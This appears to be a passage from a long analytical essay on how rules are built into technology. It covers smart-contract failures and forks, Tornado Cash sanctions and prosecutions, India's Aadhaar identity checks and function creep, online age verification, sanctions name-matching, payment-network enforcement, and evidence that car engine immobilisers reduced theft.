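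The legal justification transferred less well, because a recruiter, a journalist and a war-crimes investigator may all upload the same execution video, and all three copies produce the same hash. Each company decides what to do with a match, so it can send matches to a reviewer to protect reporting. YouTube had the same problem with a classifier in 2017, when it removed large numbers of videos that Syrian groups had collected as evidence of war crimes. It later restored many of them. The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content exempts material that people publish for journalism, research or education. It requires platforms to remove content within an hour of an order from a national authority, but it does not require them to use automatic filters.

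## What happens when the code cannot be changed?

YouTube could restore the Syrian videos because it controlled both the filter and the files. Some programmers have deliberately built systems that nobody can control in this way, mostly on blockchains. A blockchain is a shared record of who owns what, with copies on thousands of computers around the world. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them automatically when its conditions are met.

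### How a smart contract runs

*From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (Crafa, 2022) gives the example of a magazine subscription managed by a program. The reader pays a deposit into the program and then has a month to pay the annual fee. If she misses the deadline, the program sends her deposit to the publisher and ends the subscription. If her payments are up to date, she can cancel and get the deposit back. The publisher never has to sue her, and she doesn't have to trust the publisher to return her money.

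On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for such programs, this works as follows:

1. A programmer publishes the program, which receives a permanent address.
2. A user sends a signed message to that address to run one of the program's functions. She pays a fee and can attach money in ether, Ethereum's currency.
3. The computers on the network all run the function on the same inputs and compare results.
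4. They add the new balances to the shared record.

If one operator altered the program on his own computer, his results would differ from everyone else's and the network would reject them. For the same reason, the programmer can't correct a mistake in the program after publishing it unless she included a way to do so.

Many early blockchain users wanted code that nobody could change. A seller could not back out of a deal, and there was no clerk whom an official could order to freeze a payment. De Filippi and Hassan (2018), in *Blockchain Technology as a Regulatory Technology*, explain that blockchain lets large numbers of people deal with each other without knowing or trusting one another, and that the network enforces a program's rules even if they reflect no law or legal agreement.

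### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. In the spring of 2016, thousands of people invested ether worth about $150 million, roughly a seventh of all the ether in existence. They were supposed to vote on which projects to finance, and anyone who disliked the fund's direction could withdraw their share. In June, someone used this exit procedure to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million.

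The flaw was that the contract paid a departing investor before reducing her balance. On Ethereum, the recipient of a payment can be a program, which runs as soon as the money arrives. The taker's program then requested the payment again, while the contract still showed the full balance. An investor with 10 ether who repeated the request thirty times could collect 300.

Someone claiming to be the taker argued in an anonymous letter that he had merely used a feature of the contract, and threatened legal action against anyone who took the ether back. Nobody confirmed who wrote the letter, but the argument had some basis, because the terms on The DAO's website stated that the code set the terms and overrode any description of them. Volunteers then used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether to safety, and the contract processed their withdrawals just as it had processed the taker's.

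The exit procedure kept the taken ether in a new fund for about a month, which gave Ethereum's developers time to respond. They first proposed that the network ignore any transaction from that fund, but dropped the idea when researchers found that attackers could use it to clog the network. The developers then proposed a fork, a change to Ethereum's software that would move the ether to a new contract, from which investors could reclaim it. In an informal poll weighted by ether held, about 87% of the votes favoured the fork, though voters held only about 5% of all ether. Most operators installed the new software, and the fork took effect on 20 July 2016.

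A minority treated the security error as part of the contract they had signed, so Crafa slightly overstates the case in concluding that no one is really willing to do so when large sums are at stake. They kept running the old software, and their version of the record survives as Ethereum Classic, on which the taker kept his ether. They feared that if operators could reverse one unpopular transaction, governments would soon demand that they reverse others. Crafa also argues that a blockchain shifts trust to the programmers, companies, foundations and operators who keep it running, rather than replacing trust in people with trust in algorithms. The fork supports this point, because these people overruled a contract that supposedly no one could change.

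### A wallet that nobody can open

The next large failure, which involved no theft, affected users of a wallet contract written by Parity Technologies. The contract released money only when several people approved. To save on fees, hundreds of these wallets relied on one shared program, whose address was permanently written into each wallet. Parity had published that program in July 2017 to fix a flaw that thieves had used to steal about $30 million.

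The shared program had a setup function that nobody had run. On 6 November 2017, a user called devops199 ran it, which made them the program's owner. The user then deleted the program by running another function and wrote on a public forum, "I accidentally killed it." The 587 affected wallets still contained 513,774 ether, worth more than $150 million at the time, but no longer had any instructions for sending it.

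In April 2018 a developer at Parity proposed a change to Ethereum that would restore the deleted program. The case for it looked stronger than in 2016, because it wouldn't have taken money from anyone. But in another poll weighted by ether holdings, 55% of the votes were against it and 39% were in favour. Ethereum never adopted the change, so the ether is still in the wallets.

Opponents worried that rescues would become routine. The losses were also less widely shared, because the wallets held only about half a percent of all ether, and a foundation with close ties to Parity owned more than half of that. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that victims were much more likely to get a correction when many other people had also lost money.

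### Do courts treat the code as the last word?

The leading decision on contracts between computer programs comes from Singapore and concerns Quoine, a company that ran an ordinary cryptocurrency exchange, not a blockchain program. In April 2017 Quoine's staff changed some passwords and forgot to update one program, so the exchange stopped receiving prices from other markets and few offers remained on it. Quoine's software then calculated that some customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

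The best price came from a trading firm, B2C2. When its program lacked market data, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market price of roughly 0.04. B2C2 received 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held by four judges to one that Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling completed trades, which were irreversible under its own terms. Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake, as a contract can be when one party knows the other is making a fundamental error. B2C2 had traded through a program, which has no knowledge, so the majority considered what its programmer knew and intended when he wrote it. He had set the price as a precaution and had not expected to profit from anyone's error. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance,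 would have let Quoine cancel the trades because any reasonable trader who saw them would have recognised a mistake at once.

The majority's test favours whoever benefits from a malfunction, because a programmer who sets a price months in advance will rarely know about a mistake that has not yet happened. However, the court applied ordinary contract law to terms that Quoine had written, and did not hold that code overrides law. An exchange can protect itself by reserving the right to cancel trades that result from obvious errors.

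The American case over Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain, also depended on what was in the terms. Users could borrow against the value of their holdings. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself in contracts tied to the platform's own token, MNGO, and bought the token on other exchanges, which drove up its price. Mango's software then valued his position highly enough to let him borrow about $110 million in cryptocurrency. He called this a legal trading strategy and later returned about $67 million under a deal with the platform's users.

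A jury convicted Avraham Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, but Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the verdict in May 2025. He threw out the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the charges in the wrong place, and he acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes his reasons for the acquittal. Mango Markets had no terms of service, and the judge found no evidence that its "borrow" function required repayment. He also found that Eisenberg had not lied about his collateral, because the platform measured its value automatically.

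This only partly supports the claim that whatever the code allows is lawful. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge gave weight to the platform's design only for what Eisenberg did on the platform. The judge assessed Eisenberg's purchases on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market.

Prosecutors appealed and filed their arguments on 22 December 2025. They say the word "borrow" implies repayment, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid. They also argue that Mango's software was no different from a bank's loan-approval program, because people could change or pause it and did so after Eisenberg's trades. If the appeal court agrees about the user guide, a program's help pages could limit what users may lawfully do with it.

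American prosecutors have had trouble with other cases of this kind. A judge also acquitted two brothers accused of stealing $25 million in cryptocurrency in 12 seconds, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. Defendants don't always rely on the code, though. When a Maryland security consultant went on trial over about $53 million taken through bugs in the exchange Uranium Finance, his lawyer told the jury that the government could not show "whose fingers were on the keyboard", as Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told* reports.

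### When the law cannot reach the program

Tornado Cash raised the opposite problem, because a government wanted to stop a program that nobody could switch off. Ethereum's record is public, so anyone who knows a person's address can see her payments. Tornado Cash hid the trail by pooling deposits of equal size. For example, a user paid in 10 ether and received a secret code. She could later withdraw 10 ether to a new address by proving mathematically that she held one of the codes, without revealing which one. People used it to donate anonymously to Ukraine and to launder stolen money. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up their power to change the pools.

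The US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022, saying that North Korean hackers had laundered more than $455 million through it. Sanctions normally work because banks check their customers against the list, but no bank ran Tornado Cash's pools, so they kept accepting deposits and paying out. But GitHub responded to the sanctions by taking down the project's code, and Circle, which issues a digital dollar and can freeze it at any address, froze about $75,000 held in the pools.

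Six users sued, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in New Orleans, ruled in *Van Loon v Department of the Treasury* that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The statute allowed the Treasury to block "property" in which a foreigner had an interest. The court held that the unchangeable pools were not property, because no one could own them or stop anyone else, including North Korean hackers, from using them. It left Congress to fill any gap in the law. The ruling covered only contracts that nobody could change, so a contract with an administrator might still count as property. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

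Prosecutors had meanwhile charged the people who built it. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one developer, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months for money laundering. The court did not excuse him for lacking control over the pools, because he had helped design them that way. He appealed. In New York, a jury convicted his colleague Roman Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on the two undecided charges.

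Two weeks after Storm's verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without bad intent was not a crime. He said the department would not bring new licensing charges against developers of truly decentralised software who had no control over users' money. This policy gives developers a reason to give up control early, even though they would need it to stop a thief.

### Who holds the key?

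Most serious projects now include some way to intervene. The usual method is to split a contract in two. Users deal with a permanent contract that holds the money and looks up the address of a second contract, which contains the rules. An administrator with the right cryptographic key can replace that address and so change the rules quickly. Parity's wallets had a similar two-part structure but no way to change the address. Many contracts also let an administrator pause withdrawals in an emergency.

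Michael Fröwis and Rainer Böhme examined the contracts on Ethereum in 2017 and found that two in five required users to trust at least one third party, because the code they ran could change. This figure counts every contract equally, however much money it handles, and many contracts are little-used copies. In 2022 Mehdi Salehi, Jeremy Clark and Mohammad Mannan studied a sample of upgradeable contracts and found that a single account could change the rules in about half of them, while a change required several keys in about 14%. Users of upgradeable contracts depend on an administrator much as bank customers depend on a bank, though they may not know who the administrator is.

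A blockchain's operators can also intervene when a contract's administrator can't. In May 2025 an attacker exploited a faulty calculation in Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, to get credit for enormous deposits after paying in almost nothing, and took about $220 million. Within hours, the validators who approve Sui's transactions began rejecting transactions from the attacker's addresses, which froze about $162 million. The rest had already moved to Ethereum. The validators and people who had staked Sui's currency then voted, with about 91% of the voting power in favour, to install an update that moved the frozen money without the attacker's signature.

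This left Cetus's customers much better off than Parity's. But the validators could use the same method against a dissident's savings or a disputed debt, and only their own judgement and the law where they live would stop them. Researchers at the exchange Bybit reported in November 2025 that 16 of the 166 blockchains they examined already had some way to freeze funds.

Bybit had itself lost about $1.5 billion that February in an attack that would have failed if its wallet's program had been permanent. The wallet required several employees to approve each payment. Hackers, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, tampered with the website the employees used so that it showed a routine transfer. The employees were actually approving an instruction to replace the wallet's program, and the new program let the hackers empty the wallet.

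In May 2023, a group that attacked Tornado Cash gained control of the votes that governed the wider project and took some of the project's own tokens. It could not take users' deposits because the code of the pools holding them could not be changed.

Some designers try to limit the administrator's power with delays or expiry dates. The lending platform Compound made every change wait about a week, so that users who disliked it could withdraw first. In September 2021 an update began paying some users far too much, and because of the delay, nobody could stop it for days, with tens of millions of dollars at risk. The exchange Balancer let its power to pause each pool of money expire after a set period. When an attacker took more than $100 million in November 2025, Balancer could pause its newer pools but could no longer pause many of the older ones. One affected blockchain, Gnosis Chain, then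 used a fork to recover about $9 million, according to DL News.

Anyone who can repair a rule can also abuse it, or let a thief do so. If she loses the key needed to change the rule, it becomes permanent. The maker of an AI chip would face the same choice between rules that can't be repaired and rules that can be abused. Requiring several people to approve each change reduces the risk of theft but slows repairs, and it fails if someone deceives all of them, as happened at Bybit.

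Crafa proposes writing the person with this power into the contract. In her example, a customer tries out a product before buying it. The customer must not publish an evaluation during the trial, and the seller must answer the customer's questions within ten hours. The program can't detect whether either of them complies, so the contract includes a third party, called the authority, who receives 10% of the price. If someone breaks the agreement, the authority can end the trial and pay the other party. Crafa also insists that the money must never get stuck, whatever the parties do. The customer and seller have to trust the authority, which many supporters of smart contracts had hoped to avoid, but they know who it is before they pay and can hold it legally responsible.

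## How do identity and payment systems shut people out and take on new purposes?

Tornado Cash's pools paid anyone with the right secret code, but most banks and welfare offices have to know whom they are paying. In India, people usually have to scan a finger before they can collect government grain. If the scan fails, they can go home without food they are entitled to. Once a government's identity system covers nearly everyone, other agencies and companies want to use it too. They are also interested in payment networks, because almost every business needs them.

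### A fingerprint for a bag of rice

Aadhaar is a 12-digit number that the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) has issued to more than a billion people since 2010. The authority also holds their fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. Ration shops, which sell cheap government grain or give it away, check customers in four steps:

1. Beforehand, officials link the Aadhaar numbers of a household's members to its ration card.
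2. One member goes to the shop and puts a finger on the dealer's scanner.
3. The scanner sends the print and the number to UIDAI, whose computers compare the print with the one on file for that number.
4. UIDAI answers yes or no, and after a yes the dealer can record the sale.

The scan only checks whether the customer is the person who enrolled under that number. It fails if age or manual work has worn her fingertips smooth, if the shop has no signal, or if a clerk never linked her number to the card. Every step has to work on the same visit, so if four steps each worked 97% of the time, independently, about 11% of visits would fail. She can try another finger or come back the next day, but a second trip may cost her a day's wages.

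Few people can avoid the check. Kashmir Life's *Centre Says 99.7 Per Cent PDS Ration Cards Aadhaar-Linked* gives official figures from July 2026 showing electronic sales devices in 99.8% of ration shops. Business Today's *UIDAI launches new face authentication software development kit to ease Aadhaar access* (2026) puts Aadhaar checks of all kinds at about 100 million a day, and UIDAI is preparing for 250 to 300 million. If 1% of current checks failed wrongly, a million checks a day would end in wrong refusals.

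Adding a second kind of scan helps some people and creates problems for others. In June 2026 one district introduced iris scans at all 471 of its ration shops, for elderly people and labourers whose fingerprints would not scan. But the newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026) warns that anyone who has had a lens implanted since enrolling must update their record before they can get rations. Elderly people are also the most likely to have had cataract surgery, which usually involves such an implant.

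### Two trials with different results

Biometric checks can work well for poor people. In *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) studied fingerprint smartcards that the state of Andhra Pradesh used to pay pensions and the wages of a public employment programme, which guarantees each rural household 100 days of paid work a year. The state introduced the cards in random order across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people, so the economists could compare places that had the cards with places still waiting for them.

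Officials had been reporting work in villagers' names and keeping the wages. In the subdistricts with the new system, households earned 24% more from the programme while the government spent no more on it. The economists estimate that the share of spending that never reached the intended recipients fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41%. Workers also received their wages about 6 to 10 days sooner.

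The system didn't reduce access either. The share of households that had worked on the programme rose by 7 percentage points, from 42%, apparently because officials could no longer report work that hadn't been done and had to arrange real work. The time workers saved was worth about $4.5 million, slightly more than the $4 million the system cost.

Besides using fingerprints, the state moved the place of payment closer to the villages and had bank employees hand over the money. Payments became faster in villages that made this change, for people with and without cards, but leakage fell only among cardholders. This breakdown is less certain than the main results because it did not come from the random assignment.

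The same economists found much more harm in Jharkhand, where ration shops adopted Aadhaar. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) report in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* that corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

Jharkhand first required fingerprint checks at ration shops, introducing them in random order across 132 subdistricts. According to the study's 2020 working version, this step alone did not reduce leakage, and households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about a tenth of their benefits. A dealer could still scan a customer's finger, record 25 kilograms and hand over 22, because the scanner did not weigh the grain.

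In mid-2017 the state began using the scanners' records to calculate how much grain each dealer should have left, and deducted that amount from his next delivery. This reduced leakage sharply. But some dealers no longer had the grain, so their customers received less. The state abandoned the deductions after a few months.

The economist Jean Drèze and others thought this record was worse than the researchers' summaries suggested. They called it "pain without gain" and argued that the short period of deductions did not change that conclusion. Muralidharan and his colleagues defended their interpretation. The judgment depends largely on how much weight one gives the second stage, which reduced corruption but did not last.

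State officials also cancelled ration cards that they believed belonged to "ghosts", people who did not exist. The Wire reported that close to 88% of the cancelled cards in the economists' sample belonged to genuine households, though some of these households may have lost their entitlement for another reason. In September 2017 an 11-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died after officials had cancelled her family's card because it was not linked to Aadhaar. Her mother said Santoshi had starved, while officials blamed malaria.

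The states' results differed mostly because of how each treated people who could not complete a check. In Andhra Pradesh only about half of payments used smartcards after two years, and villagers without a card still got their money. In Jharkhand a household without a working link could lose its grain, and later its card. Nobody randomised this difference, and the programmes differed in other ways. For example, Jharkhand left the grain with the old dealers. But the losses in Jharkhand's first stage fell on households without a link, as one would expect if the lack of an alternative caused the losses.

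Dishonest officials can exploit an alternative to the scan. But leakage in Andhra Pradesh fell by 41% even though half of the payments bypassed the cards, so the state could stop much of the fraud without requiring the check for every payment. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar later summarised both studies and put building in safeguards first among five policy suggestions.

In 2026 Indian authorities were still tightening identity checks for some benefits while relaxing them for others. Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026) reports that the central government planned to disable the cards and gave their holders three months to reactivate them through an electronic identity check. An unused card may belong to someone who has died or moved, or to someone whose fingerprints don't scan. In the same month the social justice ministry announced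 that people could receive benefits from its schemes without Aadhaar, according to Patrika's *आधार के बिना भी मिलेगा योजना का लाभ* (2026).

### From welfare number to hotel check-in

UIDAI introduced Aadhaar as a voluntary number that would help people claim benefits. Over the next fifteen years it acquired many other uses.

| Year | New use | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Voluntary identity number, mainly for welfare | The government, without a statute |
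| 2016 | Condition for receiving benefits; companies may also ask for it | Parliament |
| 2017 | Filing income tax returns | Parliament |
| 2017 | Keeping a mobile number or bank account | Government departments |
| 2019 | Optional proof of identity for banks and phone companies | Parliament |
| 2025 | Private services such as travel, hotels and online shopping | The electronics ministry, by amending its rules |

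Section 57 of the 2016 Act let companies ask for Aadhaar. According to The Quint, this provision led to the many messages telling Indians to link their bank accounts, phone numbers and mobile wallets to Aadhaar. For phone numbers, the telecoms department also relied on a Supreme Court order, but judges later pointed out that the order had not made linking compulsory.

In September 2018 the Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar as a whole and let the government keep requiring it for welfare and tax. Business Standard's *SC declares Aadhaar constitutionally valid, strikes down some provisions* reports that the judges struck down requirements to link Aadhaar to bank accounts, mobile phones and school admissions. According to IndiaSpend, they also held that private companies' access to the identity database was unconstitutional and that individuals must be able to complain about the use of their data.

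Private use came back in stages. Parliament let banks and phone companies accept Aadhaar as an optional proof of identity in 2019. In January 2025, the electronics ministry (MeitY) opened Aadhaar checks to private companies in sectors including online shopping, travel, hospitality and health. Under the process described in MeitY's *Notification of Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance* (2025), a company applies to the relevant central or state ministry, UIDAI examines the application, and MeitY decides on UIDAI's recommendation. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, companies can use the process for purposes listed in the ministry's 2020 rules. One of those purposes, "promoting ease of living", seems broad enough to cover almost any consumer service.

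By November 2026 another 300 organisations had signed up for offline checks, in which the customer shows a digitally signed record and the organisation does not query UIDAI's database. UIDAI expects these checks to replace the photocopies that many businesses keep in breach of the Aadhaar Act (Daily Pioneer, *UIDAI onboards 300 offline verification seeking entities*). That would improve privacy at hotels and clinics, but also make it normal for them to ask for Aadhaar. UIDAI also plans to extend the system to Indians living abroad (Macdonald, 2026, *UIDAI plans Aadhaar reforms for Indians abroad as it broadens domestic use*).

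### When is a new use function creep?

Some of these changes were ordinary reforms. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. The change looks like one more small step but alters what the system is for. An earlier version of the abstract explains that innovation can transform a system too, but people speak of creep when nobody has properly acknowledged the transformation and so nobody has debated it.

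On this definition, a new purpose can be legitimate if its sponsors admit that it changes the system and those affected have a real chance to reject it. The tax link comes fairly close to meeting these conditions because Parliament passed it openly, although many people had given their fingerprints when officials still described enrolment as voluntary. The phone link is a much clearer case of creep. A department presented a major new condition on owning a phone as compliance with an existing court order, which left little room to argue about whether the condition was a good idea.

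The 2025 rules are harder to classify. The ministry publicly announced them as an expansion, so they were not imperceptible. But each later approval admits only one more company, and no legislature votes on it. After enough approvals, people may need Aadhaar for much of daily life without anyone having decided that they should.

An essay published by the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, argues that the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of these systems, so people should expect them to be repurposed. It criticises Koops and others for treating function creep as an exception. Aadhaar and the copyright locks that spread from films to tractors both support the essay's view, but Koops's distinction is still useful for judging particular changes. If new uses are predictable, a legislature can list the permitted ones in the original statute and require a new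 vote for any addition.

Officials in China put covid health codes to a new use without any debate. During the pandemic, people needed a green code on their phones to take trains and enter many buildings, while a red code meant quarantine. In June 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest because the banks had frozen their deposits. Their codes turned red. City investigators found that officials had arranged red codes for 1,317 depositors, including 871 who were not in Zhengzhou, and the city punished five officials.

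This was a plain abuse of power, and the depositors noticed it at once. The officials needed no new technology, because they only had to change entries in a database already used to control people's movements. Singapore dealt with a similar problem more openly. Its government had promised to use data from a contact-tracing app only against covid, then admitted in January 2021 that the police could also obtain it. After public criticism, parliament passed a law that limited police use to serious crimes.

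### Can a website tell how old its users are?

Age checks extend identity checks to websites that people used to visit anonymously. Since 25 July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required sites that carry pornography to use "highly effective" checks to keep children out. Users may have to upload an identity document, enter credit card details, or take a selfie so that software can estimate their age.

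Estimates of age from a face are least reliable near the legal limit, because people just above and just below it look alike. In an Australian government trial in 2025, age-estimation systems wrongly put 8.5% of 16-year-olds below 16. A site can reduce such errors by asking for a document that proves age when the estimate is close to the limit, but many teenagers don't have one, and the site or its contractor then has to handle sensitive files.

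The largest pornography sites adopted age checks in Britain, and many users looked for ways around them. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through another country, so websites treat her as a foreign visitor. According to Ofcom, the British regulator, the number of daily VPN app users rose from about 650,000 before the deadline to more than 1.4 million in mid-August 2025, then fell to around 900,000 by November. These figures don't show how many of the new users were children, and an adult may use a VPN because she doesn't want to show her passport to a pornography site.

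Some users fooled the checks directly. Within days of the deadline, people found they could pass the face scan on Discord, a chat service, by pointing the camera at a character from the video game *Death Stranding*. Developers can fix a trick like this, but it worked for anyone who read about it.

Sites that comply may also lose visitors to sites that don't. Ofcom fined one pornography company, AVS Group, £1 million in December 2025 for inadequate age checks. In February 2026 Aylo, which owns Pornhub, closed its sites to British users who had not already verified their age, and argued that the law was pushing people towards sites that ignored it. Aylo had a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument deserves some weight because a regulator can supervise a few large companies more easily than thousands of small foreign sites.

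The clearest privacy failure came from an appeals process. In October 2025 Discord announced that hackers had breached a customer-service contractor and might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Many of these users had sent the documents to challenge a decision about their age. Discord had given wrongly blocked users a remedy, but using it required them to hand over the documents that the hackers may have taken.

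Australia went further and required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from having an account. The rule took effect on 10 December 2025, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for platforms and no penalties for children or parents. In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so either many children must have had several accounts, or some of the accounts belonged to older people or to nobody in particular.

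The number of closed accounts is a poor measure of how many children left, because a child can open a new account with a false birth date or an older sibling's face. In March 2026 Australia's online safety regulator reported that many under-16s still had accounts and said it was investigating several of the largest platforms. The law may still help some children in a way this number doesn't measure, because parents can more easily refuse a child an account when most of the child's friends don't have one.

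### Why most sanctions alerts are false

Banks also check identity to avoid handling money for people under sanctions. Governments publish lists of people and companies that nobody may do business with, and a bank's software checks the names in each payment against those lists.

Looking only for exact matches would miss too many sanctioned people, because a name written in Arabic or Russian can have many spellings in English, and a person can drop a middle name. The software therefore scores how similar two names are, for instance by counting the letter changes needed to turn one into the other. "Hasan" and "Hassan" differ by one letter. If the score passes a threshold, the software stops the payment and an employee compares other details, such as the date of birth.

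Very few payments involve a sanctioned person, so most alerts are false, just as half of a good upload filter's flags can be. If 20 of a bank's million daily payments involve such a person and the software wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, employees have to review about 5,000 false alerts a day to find at most 20 real ones. Banks have good reason to accept this many false alerts, because requiring closer matches could make them miss a real one and face a large fine, while delaying an innocent customer's payment usually costs them much less.

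Someone who shares a name with a person on a sanctions list may be turned away by other businesses as well as by banks. In 2011 a car dealer in California refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez because a report from the credit agency TransUnion described him as a potential match for people on the US sanctions list. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, although it had his date of birth. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. In 2021 the US Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could claim damages for the alerts, because the others had not suffered a concrete harm.

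TransUnion could have avoided many of these errors by comparing dates of birth, which is cheaper than having employees review thousands of alerts and would not have weakened the check much. The remaining problem is that customers bear the harm of false matches. A bank can expect a government penalty if it releases a forbidden payment, but a customer whose payment it wrongly holds may not even learn why.

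### Banks and card companies as enforcers

Once banks had the staff and software to block payments that broke sanctions, governments could ask them to enforce other rules. In February 2022 truck drivers and others who opposed covid restrictions occupied the centre of Ottawa and blocked border crossings. The Canadian government declared an emergency and ordered banks to stop serving people who took part in the illegal protests. The police passed names to the banks, which froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million. The banks did not need a court order, and the emergency rules protected them from lawsuits if they acted in good faith.

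The freezes put pressure on the protesters without physical force, and the government ended the emergency after nine days. But a frozen joint account also left a spouse without money for rent or food. Paul Rouleau, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that the emergency declaration had been justified but criticised the lack of a clear way for people who stopped protesting to have their accounts unfrozen. The Federal Court disagreed in 2024, ruling that the declaration was unreasonable and that the financial measures had violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. An appeal court upheld the ruling in January 2026, almost four years after the banks released the money.

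Canada's government issued a public order that people could challenge in court, but card companies can enforce rules that no legislature has passed. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, urged payment companies to act against games that depicted rape and incest. In July 2025 Steam, the online game shop, banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed many sexually explicit games. Its smaller competitor itch.io hid all its adult games from search results.

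Game developers then struggled to find out who had made the decision. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or demanded restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that the payment processors had cited Mastercard's rule against transactions that could damage Mastercard's brand. Each company could truthfully attribute the decision to another. A developer whose lawful game disappeared had no contract with Mastercard and no obvious place to appeal.

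Itch.io could stay open without adult games but not without card payments. It had to act quickly, so it hid every adult game, far more than the campaign had complained about, and reviewed them afterwards. It later restored many of the free ones, which need no payment processor.

There is a serious case for enforcing the law through payment systems, because many criminals need to take money from ordinary customers. In 2011 Kirill Levchenko and colleagues traced the businesses behind spam emails and bought some of the medicines, counterfeit goods and software on offer. They found that only three banks handled the payments for 95% of the goods advertised. In 2012 Damon McCoy and colleagues studied what happened when brand owners complained to card networks. Sellers often lost their merchant accounts as a result, and repeated complaints badly disrupted some businesses. Finding a new bank took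 spammers much longer than replacing a website address, which they could do in minutes.

Payment companies can also change how a large platform operates. In December 2020 the *New York Times* described videos on Pornhub that showed rape and child abuse. Mastercard and Visa then stopped processing payments for the site. Within days Pornhub removed every video from unverified users, about 10 million. Victims had tried for years to get individual videos taken down, often without success. But many of the deleted videos must have been lawful, and performers who had nothing to do with the abuse lost income from card payments.

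Cutting off payments works best against a business that breaks the law openly and has few alternatives to cards. It is a much worse way to decide which lawful games people may buy. American courts have set one limit on how officials can use it. In 2015 the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, pressed Visa and Mastercard to stop serving Backpage, a classified-advertising site that he blamed for sex trafficking, and both companies did. A federal appeals court ordered him to stop pressuring them, because he was using threats to suppress speech without going to court. The ruling applies only to government officials, so it would not have helped a game developer whose work disappeared after a private campaign.

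## Where has building the rule in worked?

Robodebt and the Dutch childcare affair are well documented because they went badly wrong and led to lawsuits and inquiries. A built-in rule that works leaves no such record, and the people it protects may not know about it. In a British survey from 2006–07, owners reported that 46% of cars had an engine immobiliser, a device that stops thieves from starting a car. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) puts the true share at 70% or more, because about 70% of cars dated from 1998 or later, when the device was compulsory.

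A collection of scandals can't show how often built-in rules fail, and the successes that researchers have studied aren't a random sample either. Researchers can measure a built-in rule's effect only if somebody counts the forbidden act, such as car theft, and if there is a comparison group of people or machines without the device that enforces the rule. Nobody can calculate a success rate from such studies, but they do show what the working cases have in common.

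### A car that needs the right key

An immobiliser stops a car's engine from starting unless it detects a coded signal from a chip in the key. Before immobilisers, a thief could start many cars by connecting the right wires. The European Union has required them in all new passenger cars since October 1998.

The risk of theft also depends on a car's age, so comparing new cars with old ones would misstate the device's effect. Van Ours and Vollaard instead relied on manufacturers having made the device standard in different models at different times between 1995 and 1998. They followed 24 models in Dutch theft records from 1995 to 2008 and compared cars of the same model with and without it, allowing for age and calendar year.

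Some thieves switched to older cars, which they could recognise by the number plate or shape. Even counting those thefts, the published version of the study, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), estimates that the device reduced car theft by 40%. Manufacturers had to fit 34 cars at €50 each, or €1,700 in all, to prevent one theft. The 2013 version cites an estimate that a stolen vehicle costs society about €6,600. It also reports that the effect was about twice as large for small, cheap cars as for bigger ones, probably because joyriders gave up more easily than professionals.

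The American evidence is similar. A 1984 law made manufacturers mark the parts of often-stolen models unless they fitted an approved anti-theft device, and General Motors began fitting immobilisers in 1986. Farrell (2025), in *The great American car crime decline*, compared the GM models that received immobilisers with similar models that did not. Between 1983–88 and 1992–95, annual thefts of new cars fell from 9.5 to 2.1 per 1,000 for models with immobilisers, but only from 4.5 to 4.3 for those without. GM chose which models to protect rather than selecting them at random, but the theft rate for those models had been high for six years running, so one bad year cannot explain the drop.

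Farrell goes further and credits immobilisers with the whole 80% fall in American car theft between 1990 and 2020. That claim is harder to accept because his matched comparison ends in 1995. British and Australian studies, which he disputes, attributed about half of the decline in those countries to immobilisers.

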